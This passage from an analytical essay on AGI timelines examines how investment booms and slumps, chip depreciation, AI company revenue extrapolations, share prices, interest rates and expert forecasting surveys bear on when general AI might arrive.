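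The two AI winters are weak evidence about what would happen now. AI spending in 1985 was $1 billion, or about 0.02% of US output, and it is now about a hundred times as large relative to the economy. Funding also fell in both winters because the technology had disappointed its users, whereas today's models prove famous theorems and their makers' revenue has been growing several-fold a year. A slump in the next few years would probably look more like the telecoms bust, in which a useful technology had too much capacity and debt.

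Research continued during the AI winters. Senator notes that statistical learning, in which a program derives rules from data, began to emerge from laboratories during the second winter. Modern AI developed from this approach rather than from expert systems.

### Perez's theory of technological revolutions

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies how societies absorb new technologies, set out the best-known theory of these booms in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides each technological revolution into two periods. In the installation period, investors pay for new infrastructure, and their expectations gradually drift away from what businesses can earn from it. This period ends in a frenzy of speculation, usually followed by a crash. In the deployment period, companies that make and sell things take over from speculators, the technology becomes cheap and common,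 and its benefits spread widely. Perez calls the best years of this period a golden age.

Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s. The first was based on mechanised factories, the second on railways, the third on steel and electricity, and the fourth on cars and mass production. The fifth is information technology, which she dates from Intel's microprocessor of 1971.

AI's place in this scheme is disputed. Alhambra Partners' *Weekly Market Pulse The Turning Point* argues that AI is nearing the end of its frenzy, so a crash is close. Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* describes another view, which Perez herself has advanced. On this view, AI belongs to the deployment period of the computer revolution, which already had its crash in the dot-com bust, and AI might avoid a catastrophic one. But in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI*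 (2025), Perez says, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash". Its columnist concludes that one or more crashes seem likely before AI's golden age.

Perez's theory gives little support to the idea that several cycles remain. It has one main turning point in each revolution, so on these readings AI has either one major crash ahead of it or none. There could be several before AGI only if AGI belongs to a later revolution. The theory also describes how society comes to benefit from a technology, while the argument about AGI is over when it will be invented. And because the theory rests on only five cases with flexible dates, it can't be used to predict when a crash will come or how long recovery will take.

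### What a bust leaves behind

British and American railway investors lost fortunes, but the track stayed in use. After the telecoms bust, sending data had become so cheap by 2003 that companies could start businesses that were impossible before. Senator reports that some programming techniques from the expert systems boom spread through the rest of computer science, and that Oracle and other database makers built rule-processing into their products.

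Chips lose their value faster than fibre, which could sit unused for a decade and still find customers. In *AI investors are starting to wonder is this just a bubble*, the investor David Cahn rejects the comparison with railways because AI chips quickly become obsolete and give their owner little power to set prices. If the computing that a dollar buys improves by 30% a year, a new chip does 3.7 times as much as one bought for the same price five years earlier, and nearly 14 times as much as one bought ten years earlier. Chips left unused for a decade would therefore be close to worthless.

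This makes a series of AI cycles more expensive than a series of railway cycles. Each generation of railway builders could add to the track the last one had laid, whereas AI companies would have to buy most of their computers again.

The rest of a data centre lasts longer than its chips. The building would survive a slump, as would the grid connection and transformers, which developers often wait longest for. The next boom could therefore start faster than this one did, because companies could put new chips into old buildings. Even if every AI company closed, people could still run the models whose weights are already public, and researchers would still know how to train new ones.

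### Counting the booms

Wachter and Wachter's figures allow a rough count. Capex at their five companies grew from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026, a 4.9-fold expansion. Suppose that AGI requires investment of $10 trillion a year, a figure that already assumes twenty years of cheaper chips. That is about 13 times the 2026 level, so the number of further expansions of the same size is

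n = ln(10,000 / 755) / ln(755 / 155) ≈ 2.58 / 1.58 ≈ 1.6.

This count assumes that spending stays flat during slumps. It usually falls, so the next boom has to recover the loss before spending can reach a new high. If the present boom stopped at $755 billion, and spending then halved in each slump and grew 4.9-fold in each boom, every peak would be only about 2.4 times the last. The right-hand column of the table shows how many more booms would be needed in that case.

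| Investment needed per year | Multiple of 2026 spending | Expansions like 2022–26 | Further booms if each slump halves spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $3 trillion | 4.0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| $10 trillion | 13 | 1.6 | 3 |
| $30 trillion | 40 | 2.3 | 5 |
| $100 trillion | 132 | 3.1 | 6 |

If AGI requires $10 trillion of investment, three more eight-year cycles would put it around 2050, which fits reasonably well with the assumption that chips keep getting cheaper for twenty years. If it requires $1 trillion, it could arrive without a slump first, because Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies to pass that level in 2027.

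The answer depends heavily on how fast chips improve. At 30% a year, a dollar buys 190 times as much computing after twenty years (1.3²⁰) but only 14 times as much after ten. If the $10 trillion target is based on that rate, the same computing would cost about $138 trillion a year in 2036, which is more than the world economy produces. Anyone who expects AGI within ten years must therefore think it needs much less computing than the target implies.

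Better software lowers the cost. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling tenfold every two years, according to 80,000 Hours. One tenfold gain beyond whatever the target already assumes would reduce the cost from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, and the number of investment cycles from 1.6 to 0.2. However, researchers measure these gains on things AI can already do, and the gains may not carry over to abilities no model has yet.

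The assumed size of a cycle is also arbitrary, since a boom can raise spending more than 4.9-fold. If this one lasts through 2027 and reaches $1,090 billion, spending will have grown sevenfold, and only 1.1 more expansions of that size would be needed to reach $10 trillion. The arithmetic can't establish that several cycles remain, because the result depends mostly on the cost of AGI, which nobody knows. Anyone who argues that several remain has to believe that AGI will cost many times what companies spend now and that software won't bring the cost down soon.

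### How much would a slump slow AI down?

Whether each slump would delay general AI by years depends on how closely AI progress follows spending. The largest training runs cost around $500 million in computing, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If revenue falls short of expectations, companies may cut spending sharply, and progress would then depend more on better methods than on bigger computers.

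Better methods also take computing to find. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the connection. They start from METR's measure of AI ability, the length of task that a model can complete. In their model this length depends on the computing used for training, multiplied by A, the efficiency of the software. Efficiency improves according to

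dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the computing that researchers use for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly good ideas become harder to find. As long as computing has been growing steadily, this leads to a simple result:

growth rate of task length = constant × growth rate of research computing.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if computing grows half as fast, so does the length of task that AI can manage. To check one part of the model, they looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. Task length rose with training computing roughly as predicted. After they allowed each family and test its own starting point, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation. They don't consider this decisive, partly because the gains seemed to level off for the largest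 models.

Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which computing grows more slowly from about 2028, the model projects that AI will succeed half the time at month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays come from slower growth alone, without any crash. The projected dates are probably too late, because AI has improved faster since then. In the data used for the model, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, and 80,000 Hours now puts the doubling time at four months. The proportional relationship may still hold.

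The same equation can be used to estimate how software would progress if research computing stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency now improves about 3.5-fold a year. If β is 1, efficiency would still improve about 2.25-fold in the first year of a freeze, but only 4.8-fold over three years instead of 43-fold. So software would keep improving through a slump, as optimists say, but much more slowly.

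The total computing power in use can keep growing after spending falls, because companies keep the computers they already have. Suppose the computing power sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, chips last five years, and sales then halve and stay there. The total in use still grows by 29% in the first year of the slump, 21% in the second, 13% in the third and 3% in the fourth. It shrinks in the fifth, when the chips from the last year of the boom wear out. If research computing followed the total, the proportional rule implies that a task length that had been doubling every four months would at first take more than a year to double, and longer after that. A short slump would therefore delay AGI without stopping progress, while one that lasted five years or more would do much greater damage.

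Some people expect even less effect. Yoon, in *2026 Predictions*, expected the bubble to burst in 2026 but thought this wouldn't cause an AI winter, because the pace of data-centre construction isn't the main limit on the best research. The work by Whitfill and colleagues suggests that computing power matters more than Yoon thought, and so does recent experience. Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of the trend on a range of tests, and 80,000 Hours reports that the leading explanation is a much larger initial training run.

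The laboratories might also change what they work on. *Finance and AI Timelines*, written in April 2025, argues that a falling stock market would force AI companies to chase profits by building customer-service agents instead of an AI researcher, which would earn nothing unless it led to AGI. The choice seems less stark now, because programming agents have become one of the industry's main products and also speed up AI research. A laboratory with little cash might still drop its more speculative experiments.

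One reader of that essay replied that Google and xAI could pay for their own research, Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic, and the American and Chinese governments might step in rather than lose a race. This is a good objection to the idea that a crash would halt AI research. In the year to September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together still generated more cash from their operations than they spent on capex. They could probably keep investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year without borrowing, if their shareholders let them. A $10 billion training run would be a small part of that. Rich companies might even gain from a crash at first, since failed competitors' chips would be cheap to rent.

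But the objection is much stronger for the next training run than for one that costs fifty times as much. If AGI needs only a little more computing power than laboratories use now, a slump might delay it by a year or two. If it needs $10 trillion a year, no company could pay for it out of savings, and even the largest governments would struggle, because that is nearly a tenth of the world's output. The delay caused by a crash therefore depends on the unknown cost of AGI, as does the number of booms needed to reach it.

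### Could AGI come within this boom?

Booms don't have to end in a slump. Senator distinguishes three endings. In "disillusionment", the technology fails to meet expectations and funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In "realism", enthusiasm fades gradually until people use the technology where it works. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He puts the internet in this last group, but it also ruined many of its investors, so the endings can overlap.

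AI might also earn enough to keep the boom going. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading companies' revenue grew threefold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a 5.5-fold rate in 2026 up to the end of September. Spending is still far ahead of revenue, and lenders became more cautious in the autumn, but growth near this rate would soon remove the usual reason for a crash. For that to happen, customers would have to find uses for AI about as quickly as companies build the computers to run it.

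Wachter and Wachter treat further jumps in AI productivity as "far from certain". They roughly estimate from share prices that, after 2030, such a jump has about a 4% chance of happening in any year, which implies an average wait of 25 years. If investors are right and the AI industry doesn't reach AGI in this boom, it could wait a long time for the next one. But the estimate relies on a simple model and on prices that may be part of a bubble.

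In his guide for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a crash. AI has improved quickly because the money, chips and researchers devoted to it have grown several-fold within a few years, and he expects this growth to meet limits between about 2028 and 2032. AI chips already take up about half of TSMC's most advanced production. Once they have taken most of the rest, their output can grow only as fast as TSMC and ASML expand. Todd thinks chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips also becoming about 30% more efficient each year, the computing power available for training would grow by roughly 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently.

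Researchers would run short too, because each discovery makes the next one harder, so progress needs an ever-larger workforce. Todd estimates that if growth in both computing and staff slowed dramatically, two years' worth of progress would take five to seven years. AGI is therefore likely either to come soon, while the inputs are still growing fast, or to take much longer.

This is a stronger reason to expect a long wait than the argument from investment cycles, because it doesn't depend on a crash or on AGI having a particular price. Slow, steady growth could take as long as a series of booms. If capex rose by 20% a year, it would take about 14 years to grow 13-fold. The limits might also ease. If AI were earning trillions of dollars, TSMC and ASML would have far more money and reason to expand, and AI might take over some of the researchers' work.

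Todd very roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI capable of transforming the economy arrives in the next few years. He gives 30% to a middle scenario, in which progress slows after 2029 but such AI still arrives before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including a future in which AI remains a tool for decades. A wait of several full investment cycles would fall into this last group. Todd warns that his estimates can change by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

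## What dates for AGI follow from revenue and investment figures?

Todd's forecast depends on how fast chips, money and researchers can multiply. Other forecasters estimate how much AI would earn if it did all office work, then project when the industry's revenue will reach that amount. Companies publish their revenue every quarter, so anyone can check these forecasts over time. The forecasts also partly reflect deployment frictions, which hold down revenue.

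### Erdil's two estimates

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, forecasts remote-work automation, the point at which AI can do all work that people could do from a computer at home. The revenue target comes from what people now earn for such work:

1. US workers receive about 60% of national output, and jobs that people could do from home account for 46% of US wages. Together these give about $7.4 trillion a year.
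2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the worldwide figure would be roughly $30 trillion.
3. Most other countries have fewer office jobs, so Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion.

Erdil compares the target with the revenue of Nvidia, which sells AI chips to laboratories and large technology companies. If that revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, or 2032–33. But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years.

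Erdil thinks the straight line is much too pessimistic and prefers a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. Each doubling then takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, *n* doublings take

years = (1.43ⁿ − 1) / 0.43.

In late 2024 Nvidia's revenue was about 7.2 doublings short of the target, which gives 28 years. The main reason to expect a slowdown is that other industries have slowed. By Erdil's count, internet companies' worldwide revenue, adjusted for inflation, doubled ten times in the 1990s and at most twice since. Erdil also doubts that AI could greatly speed up its own development through better software alone. Weighing all this, Erdil's median estimate was about 20 years, or 2045, with a 30% chance of remote-work automation within ten.

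The second estimate starts from computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a report. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on harder work, so that automating all remote work will at first need at least as much computing as the human brains now doing it. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to about 10²⁵ for everyone alive. If chips keep improving at the present rate for 20 years, a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Spending $10 trillion a year would then provide

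10¹³ × 3 × 10²⁰ / (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 10²⁶ operations a second.

At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together managed 4 × 10²¹, equivalent to four million brains.

The two estimates agree less closely than they appear to. The computing available in 2045 would be ten times what all human brains provide, so AI would pass Erdil's own threshold before then. If chips improve by 30% a year, $10 trillion a year would buy enough computing to match all human brains by around 2036. Most people don't do remote work, so the threshold could be even lower. But companies may not be spending that much by 2036, since $10 trillion is about 13 times what the five biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026.

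Erdil also checked whether AI already produces more value than a human brain does from the same amount of computing. In early 2025 the industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about as many operations as Erdil assumes for one brain. The world economy produces about the same amount per person. Revenue per chip seems to have changed little since, even though models have improved greatly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that generative AI was earning $175 billion a year by June 2026. If the total computing power of AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since the end of 2024, the rate Epoch AI estimates for computing power sold each quarter, that revenue comes to about $11,000 for each H100's worth of computing.

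### Two more years of Nvidia's results

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. The next table compares its results with Erdil's three paths, which all start from the $35.08 billion that AlphaStreet's *NVDA Earnings* gives for the quarter to October 2024. The exponential path doubles every year, which is roughly the growth that a seven-to-eight-year wait for AGI implies.

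| Quarter ending | Actual revenue | Straight line | Slowing growth | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| October 2025 | $57 billion | $55 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| July 2026 | $96 billion | $70 billion | $104 billion | $118 billion |
| October 2026 | $116 billion | $75 billion | $117 billion | $140 billion |

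Nvidia's revenue stayed close to the straight line for the first year. Its growth then sped up, and revenue has now almost caught up with the path of slowing growth. In the latest quarter its annualised revenue rose by $78 billion, about four times the increase Erdil had observed.

Nvidia's annualised revenue is now $463 billion, about 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. If it doubled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, about the same date as Erdil's exponential path gave in 2025. The date from the slowing path has moved far more, from 2052 to 2040. That path now takes 14 years instead of 28, starting from today's revenue and again assuming that the first doubling takes a year. This extrapolation is only one of the considerations behind Erdil's median, but a forecaster who relied on it should now expect automation considerably sooner.

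Nvidia itself expects growth to slow to about 75% in its next financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If growth then stayed at 75%, revenue would reach $20 trillion in 2033. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, a rise of 12%. Without the extra week in that quarter, the rise would be only about 4%, compared with 20% in the quarter before. Companies often publish forecasts they expect to beat, so the forecast slowdown may not mean much.

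Relying on one company's accounts is also risky. US regulators have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, though it is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

### Greenblatt's shorter estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Erdil that the most obvious extrapolation gives about four years. AI companies may keep only a tenth of the value they create, with the rest going to their customers and others. In that case they would be earning about $2 trillion a year when AI could do all remote work. In spring 2025 they earned about $20 billion a year, and this had been tripling annually, so the wait would be

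ln(2,000 / 20) / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

Greenblatt put the date for AGI in late 2029. A similar calculation puts AI at a fifth of US output by 2029. But Greenblatt doesn't much like the method, and gave only about a 30% chance that revenue would keep growing exponentially or faster until it reached $2 trillion.

AI revenue has so far grown faster than it would by tripling every year. That rate would have taken it from $20 billion to about $104 billion by the end of October 2026, but by then OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $131 billion a year. Anthropic accounted for $81 billion of this, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI for about $50 billion. The sum is a little rough because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If the total triples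 every year from here, it will reach $2 trillion in spring 2029.

You and Bye think the latest acceleration could be temporary. The two companies' combined revenue grew at a 7.5-fold annual rate until August 2026, up from 4.7-fold in 2025, after programming agents became good enough for much wider use. OpenAI's revenue had a similar surge after ChatGPT's launch, growing more than tenfold in one year but only threefold in the next. There are already signs of slower growth. The combined total rose from about $105 billion at the end of July to $131 billion at the end of October, a 2.4-fold annual rate. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, points out that Anthropic also warns investors its growth may slow sharply, though companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk. At the 2.4-fold rate, revenue would reach $2 trillion in late 2029, as Greenblatt expected.

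### Why the dates differ so much

Erdil and Greenblatt disagree about which revenue to count, how much of it would indicate automation, and whether growth will slow. The table combines their choices, starting from autumn 2026. The last column uses Erdil's slowdown of 30% per doubling.

| Revenue counted | Target | Date if growth continues | Date if growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, $463 billion, doubling yearly | $2 trillion | 2028 | 2029 |
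| Nvidia, $463 billion, doubling yearly | $20 trillion | 2032 | 2040 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, $131 billion, tripling yearly | $2 trillion | 2029 | 2031 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, $131 billion, tripling yearly | $20 trillion | 2031 | 2045 |

A target ten times higher adds only two or three years if growth continues, but 11 to 14 years if growth slows, because the last few doublings then take the longest. Most of the gap between Erdil's and Greenblatt's estimates therefore comes from combining a high target with a slowdown.

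The $20 trillion target is probably too high for Nvidia. The company would have to collect as much as employers now pay for all remote work, which would leave nothing for AI companies and power suppliers and no savings for employers. But Greenblatt's 10% is a guess. If competition let customers buy the same work for 1% of today's wages, automating all of it would bring in $200 billion a year, little more than generative AI already earns. Revenue could also pass $2 trillion without full automation if, for example, people spent enough on AI entertainment or on AI services that no remote worker provides now.

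A common objection to using Nvidia's sales is that they measure spending on chips rather than the work AI does. Nvidia's revenue is about three and a half times OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, because companies are buying chips for customers they hope to have later. Similarly, sales of fibre-optic cable in 1999 would have been a poor guide to internet use. Some of the growth in chip sales has also come from factories switching production from other products to AI, which they can do only once.

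The laboratories' revenue is better evidence than investment because it shows that customers want to use the models. But it measures what customers pay rather than how much they benefit, and the laboratories spend heavily to earn it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

You and Bye calculate, as a deliberately naive exercise, that tripling every year would make AI revenue as large as today's world economy in about six years. Growth must therefore slow before then unless AI transforms the economy. Revenue growth this fast has always slowed long before a company reached that size, so anyone who extrapolates it to trillions of dollars needs a reason to think AI is different. They suggest one possible reason. If each new level of ability finds its own new customers, as programming agents did, revenue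 can keep growing for as long as the models keep improving. But if AI as a whole serves a single market, growth will flatten as that market fills up, however good the models get.

Businesses may not pay for AI to do work until long after it is able to, so AGI could arrive while revenue is still far below either target. The extrapolations also assume that the blockers will keep slowing revenue about as much as they have so far. The dates would be too early if chips ran short, or too late if agents could install themselves.

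### What the companies' investment implies

Wachter and Wachter use investment instead of revenue. Their estimate that productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold assumes that the five biggest spenders invest only what they expect to earn back. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. In the model a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, so if this spending only replaced what wore out, they owned $620 billion of it.
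2. A company keeps buying equipment until the next dollar's worth would earn only enough to cover wear and the return that investors require. If productivity rises by a factor *m*, the company wants *m* times as much equipment.
3. From 2024 to 2027 the companies' investment comes to $2,452 billion, about three-quarters of which was still a forecast or estimate. This money must replace a quarter of the old equipment in the first year, expand the total to *m* times its former size, and replace a quarter of the larger total in each of the next three years.

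So 2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*), which gives *m* ≈ 2.7.

Further jumps of the same size may follow in 2029 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter set the chance of each at 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Assumed chance | Output added by AI by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
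| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

In the first scenario, the companies' investments pay off, but yearly spending falls to about 40% of the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027 because once the companies own as much equipment as they want, they only need to replace what wears out. Investment could therefore slump even if AI is as useful as its builders believe.

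None of the scenarios includes a date for AGI. Even in the last one, which Wachter and Wachter call "singularity", AI produces well under half of the economy's output. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described a much more extreme scenario, with millions of AI systems each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers producing $52 trillion a year, which would take about three further jumps.

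Combining the model with Erdil's $20 trillion figure gives rough dates. After 2030, the AI sector's expected output grows by 6.8% a year. It would pass $20 trillion around 2034 after two further jumps, around 2050 after one and around 2065 after none. These dates are probably too early, because a few simulations with many jumps raise the average, while 44% of all simulations have no jump in the twenty years after 2030.

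The obvious weakness of this calculation is that the companies may be wrong. Applied to telecoms companies in 1999, it would have implied a large rise in productivity just before many of them went bankrupt. Wachter and Wachter accept that the investment may reflect a bubble, and add that a race between companies could cause overinvestment even without a bubble. If each company invests as though it will win most of the market, together they will spend more than the market can repay.

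The results for individual companies give this worry some support. Amazon's investment is justified only if productivity doubles, Alphabet's only if it triples, and Oracle's only if it rises sixfold. The three sell similar services to many of the same customers, so it is hard to see how all of them could be right. Oracle may be catching up from a small base, but it is also one of the weaker borrowers in the group. Wachter and Wachter note that companies can also invest too little, because cautious managers, or firms protecting a monopoly, would invest less than AI's productivity justified.

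### What share prices and interest rates imply

In principle, share prices should reveal what investors expect from AI, since the investors lose money if they are wrong. Wachter and Wachter's 4% yearly chance of another jump after 2030 comes from a standard formula for the value of shares:

dividend yield = required return − expected growth of dividends.

In May 2026 the annual dividends of S&P 500 companies were worth 1.06% of their share prices. If investors require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. In the model each jump adds 169% to the AI sector's productivity, so average growth of 7% requires a 4% chance of a jump each year (0.07 / 1.69 ≈ 0.04).

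The result depends much more on the assumed 8% required return than on share prices. If share prices halved, the dividend yield would double to 2.12%, but the chance of a jump would fall only to 3.5%. Assuming a required return of 7% has the same effect. The calculation also leaves out share buybacks, which many companies prefer to dividends. Nvidia's quarterly dividend costs it about $6 billion, but it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter. Counting buybacks would lower the growth that investors seem to expect. The 4% chance is therefore weak evidence of what investors expect, and it concerns jumps in productivity rather than AGI.

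The share prices of individual AI companies are no easier to interpret. Nvidia lost about $2.7 trillion of market value between its October peak and 20 November 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*), although it had just reported that its revenue had doubled. Investors were reacting to an accounting inquiry and the chief executive's resignation, and perhaps also to doubts about AI. The price doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

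Interest rates might be a better guide to when investors expect AGI than revenue and investment figures. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. If investors expected AGI within a few years, long-term rates should already have risen. They haven't risen much, and some people treat this as evidence that investors don't expect AGI that soon.

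The effect on interest rates may be too small to notice in Wachter and Wachter's model. They consider an economy in which AI produces nearly everything and another jump could come in any year. The prospect of growth raises interest rates, but uncertainty about it makes people want safe investments, which lowers rates again. If people mind risk very little, the rate on safe loans rises from 3.9% to 5.9%. With moderate risk aversion it rises from 3.6% to 4.2%, and with strong risk aversion it hardly changes, from 3.1% to 3.2%. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower US government rates by another 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The model has a single typical household that shares in the gains, but workers who expected AI to take their jobs would probably save more and push rates down further.

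## When do forecasters expect AGI, and do they count the blockers?

Share prices and interest rates are poor guides to the date of AGI, so several groups ask people for dates directly. The answers range from next year to the second half of the century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI, and partly because they define AGI differently, answered at different times, and made different allowances for law, money and politics.

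### Definitions and dates

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). In April and May 2026, it asked panel members when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI under the institute's definition, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must also meet a cost limit.

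The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. The experts' figures imply an overall chance of AGI by 2050 of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If we draw a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, though this is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

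The same experts expect AI to have large effects much sooner than they expect AGI. On average they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did, while their AGI dates imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They evidently think AI can have large effects without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a question about AGI with nearly 2,000 responses. As of February 2026, the combined forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Both dates had moved two years later over the previous year, after getting much closer since 2020, when the median was 50 years away. One of the question's four tests involves robotics, so a system that could do every office job might still fail. None of the tests requires long independent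 projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might pass without being able to do most office jobs.

In January 2025 the heads of AI companies were saying AGI was two to five years away. They know more than anyone about unreleased models, but they have to raise money, and they rarely define what they are predicting. Anthropic has been more specific than most, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for committing to a date, but argues that the prediction is too vague to score easily and unlikely to come true.

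Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now gives dates nearly as early as that. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

| Forecaster | Date made | What has to exist | Forecast | Treatment of blockers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats top professionals at non-physical work, within a cost limit, with most of the panel agreeing | 2050, if before 2100 | Included in principle, with no separate estimate |
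| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AI that passes four tests, including robotics | 50% by 2033 | Included in principle, with no separate estimate |
| Heads of AI companies | January 2025 | Usually undefined | 2–5 years | Usually unstated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Growth in computing modelled, deliberate slowdown left out |

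The LEAP panellists and Metaculus users were predicting what will actually happen, so a careful respondent should have allowed for a ban, a war or a slump in investment. The published medians don't show how much each person allowed for these. Chip supply also matters to the LEAP forecast because its definition includes a cost limit, and scarce chips would make AI expensive to run. None of the definitions in the table requires businesses to have adopted AI, so the deployment frictions that hold back insurers and hospitals should make little difference to these dates.

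Forecasters have also tended to revise their dates in the same direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected repeated forecasts from prominent researchers who used roughly comparable definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several, including Kokotajlo, Amodei and the Metaculus community, moved them later during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. The date of a forecast therefore matters. The Metaculus figures come from the start of the 2026 shift, and the LEAP survey closed before the mathematical results of the autumn.

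### Forecasting from the speed of coding

The AI Futures Project publishes its method in unusual detail. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading laboratory would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is a milestone on the way to AGI, and the group expects it to speed up the remaining progress.

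The method they trust most starts from how much faster AI makes a laboratory's programmers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the excess over 1 and assume it grows exponentially. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20, and that the excess was doubling every five months. The excess then has to rise from 1 to 19:

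months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21.

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. All three numbers are uncertain, and the next table varies them one at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
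| Speed-up needed is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.6 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |

Evidence for the first number is thin. A METR study published in February 2026 found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April, the average answer was 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between the METR and Anthropic figures.

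The doubling time matters more, and estimates of it rest largely on Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times with a model released in September 2025 and 4 times with one released seven months later. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about three and a half months because the later model was well above the long-run trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

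They argue that if employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, the excess has still been growing fast. But the two surveys aren't quite comparable. The first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean, which a few very large answers can raise. Some of the apparent growth may come from that difference.

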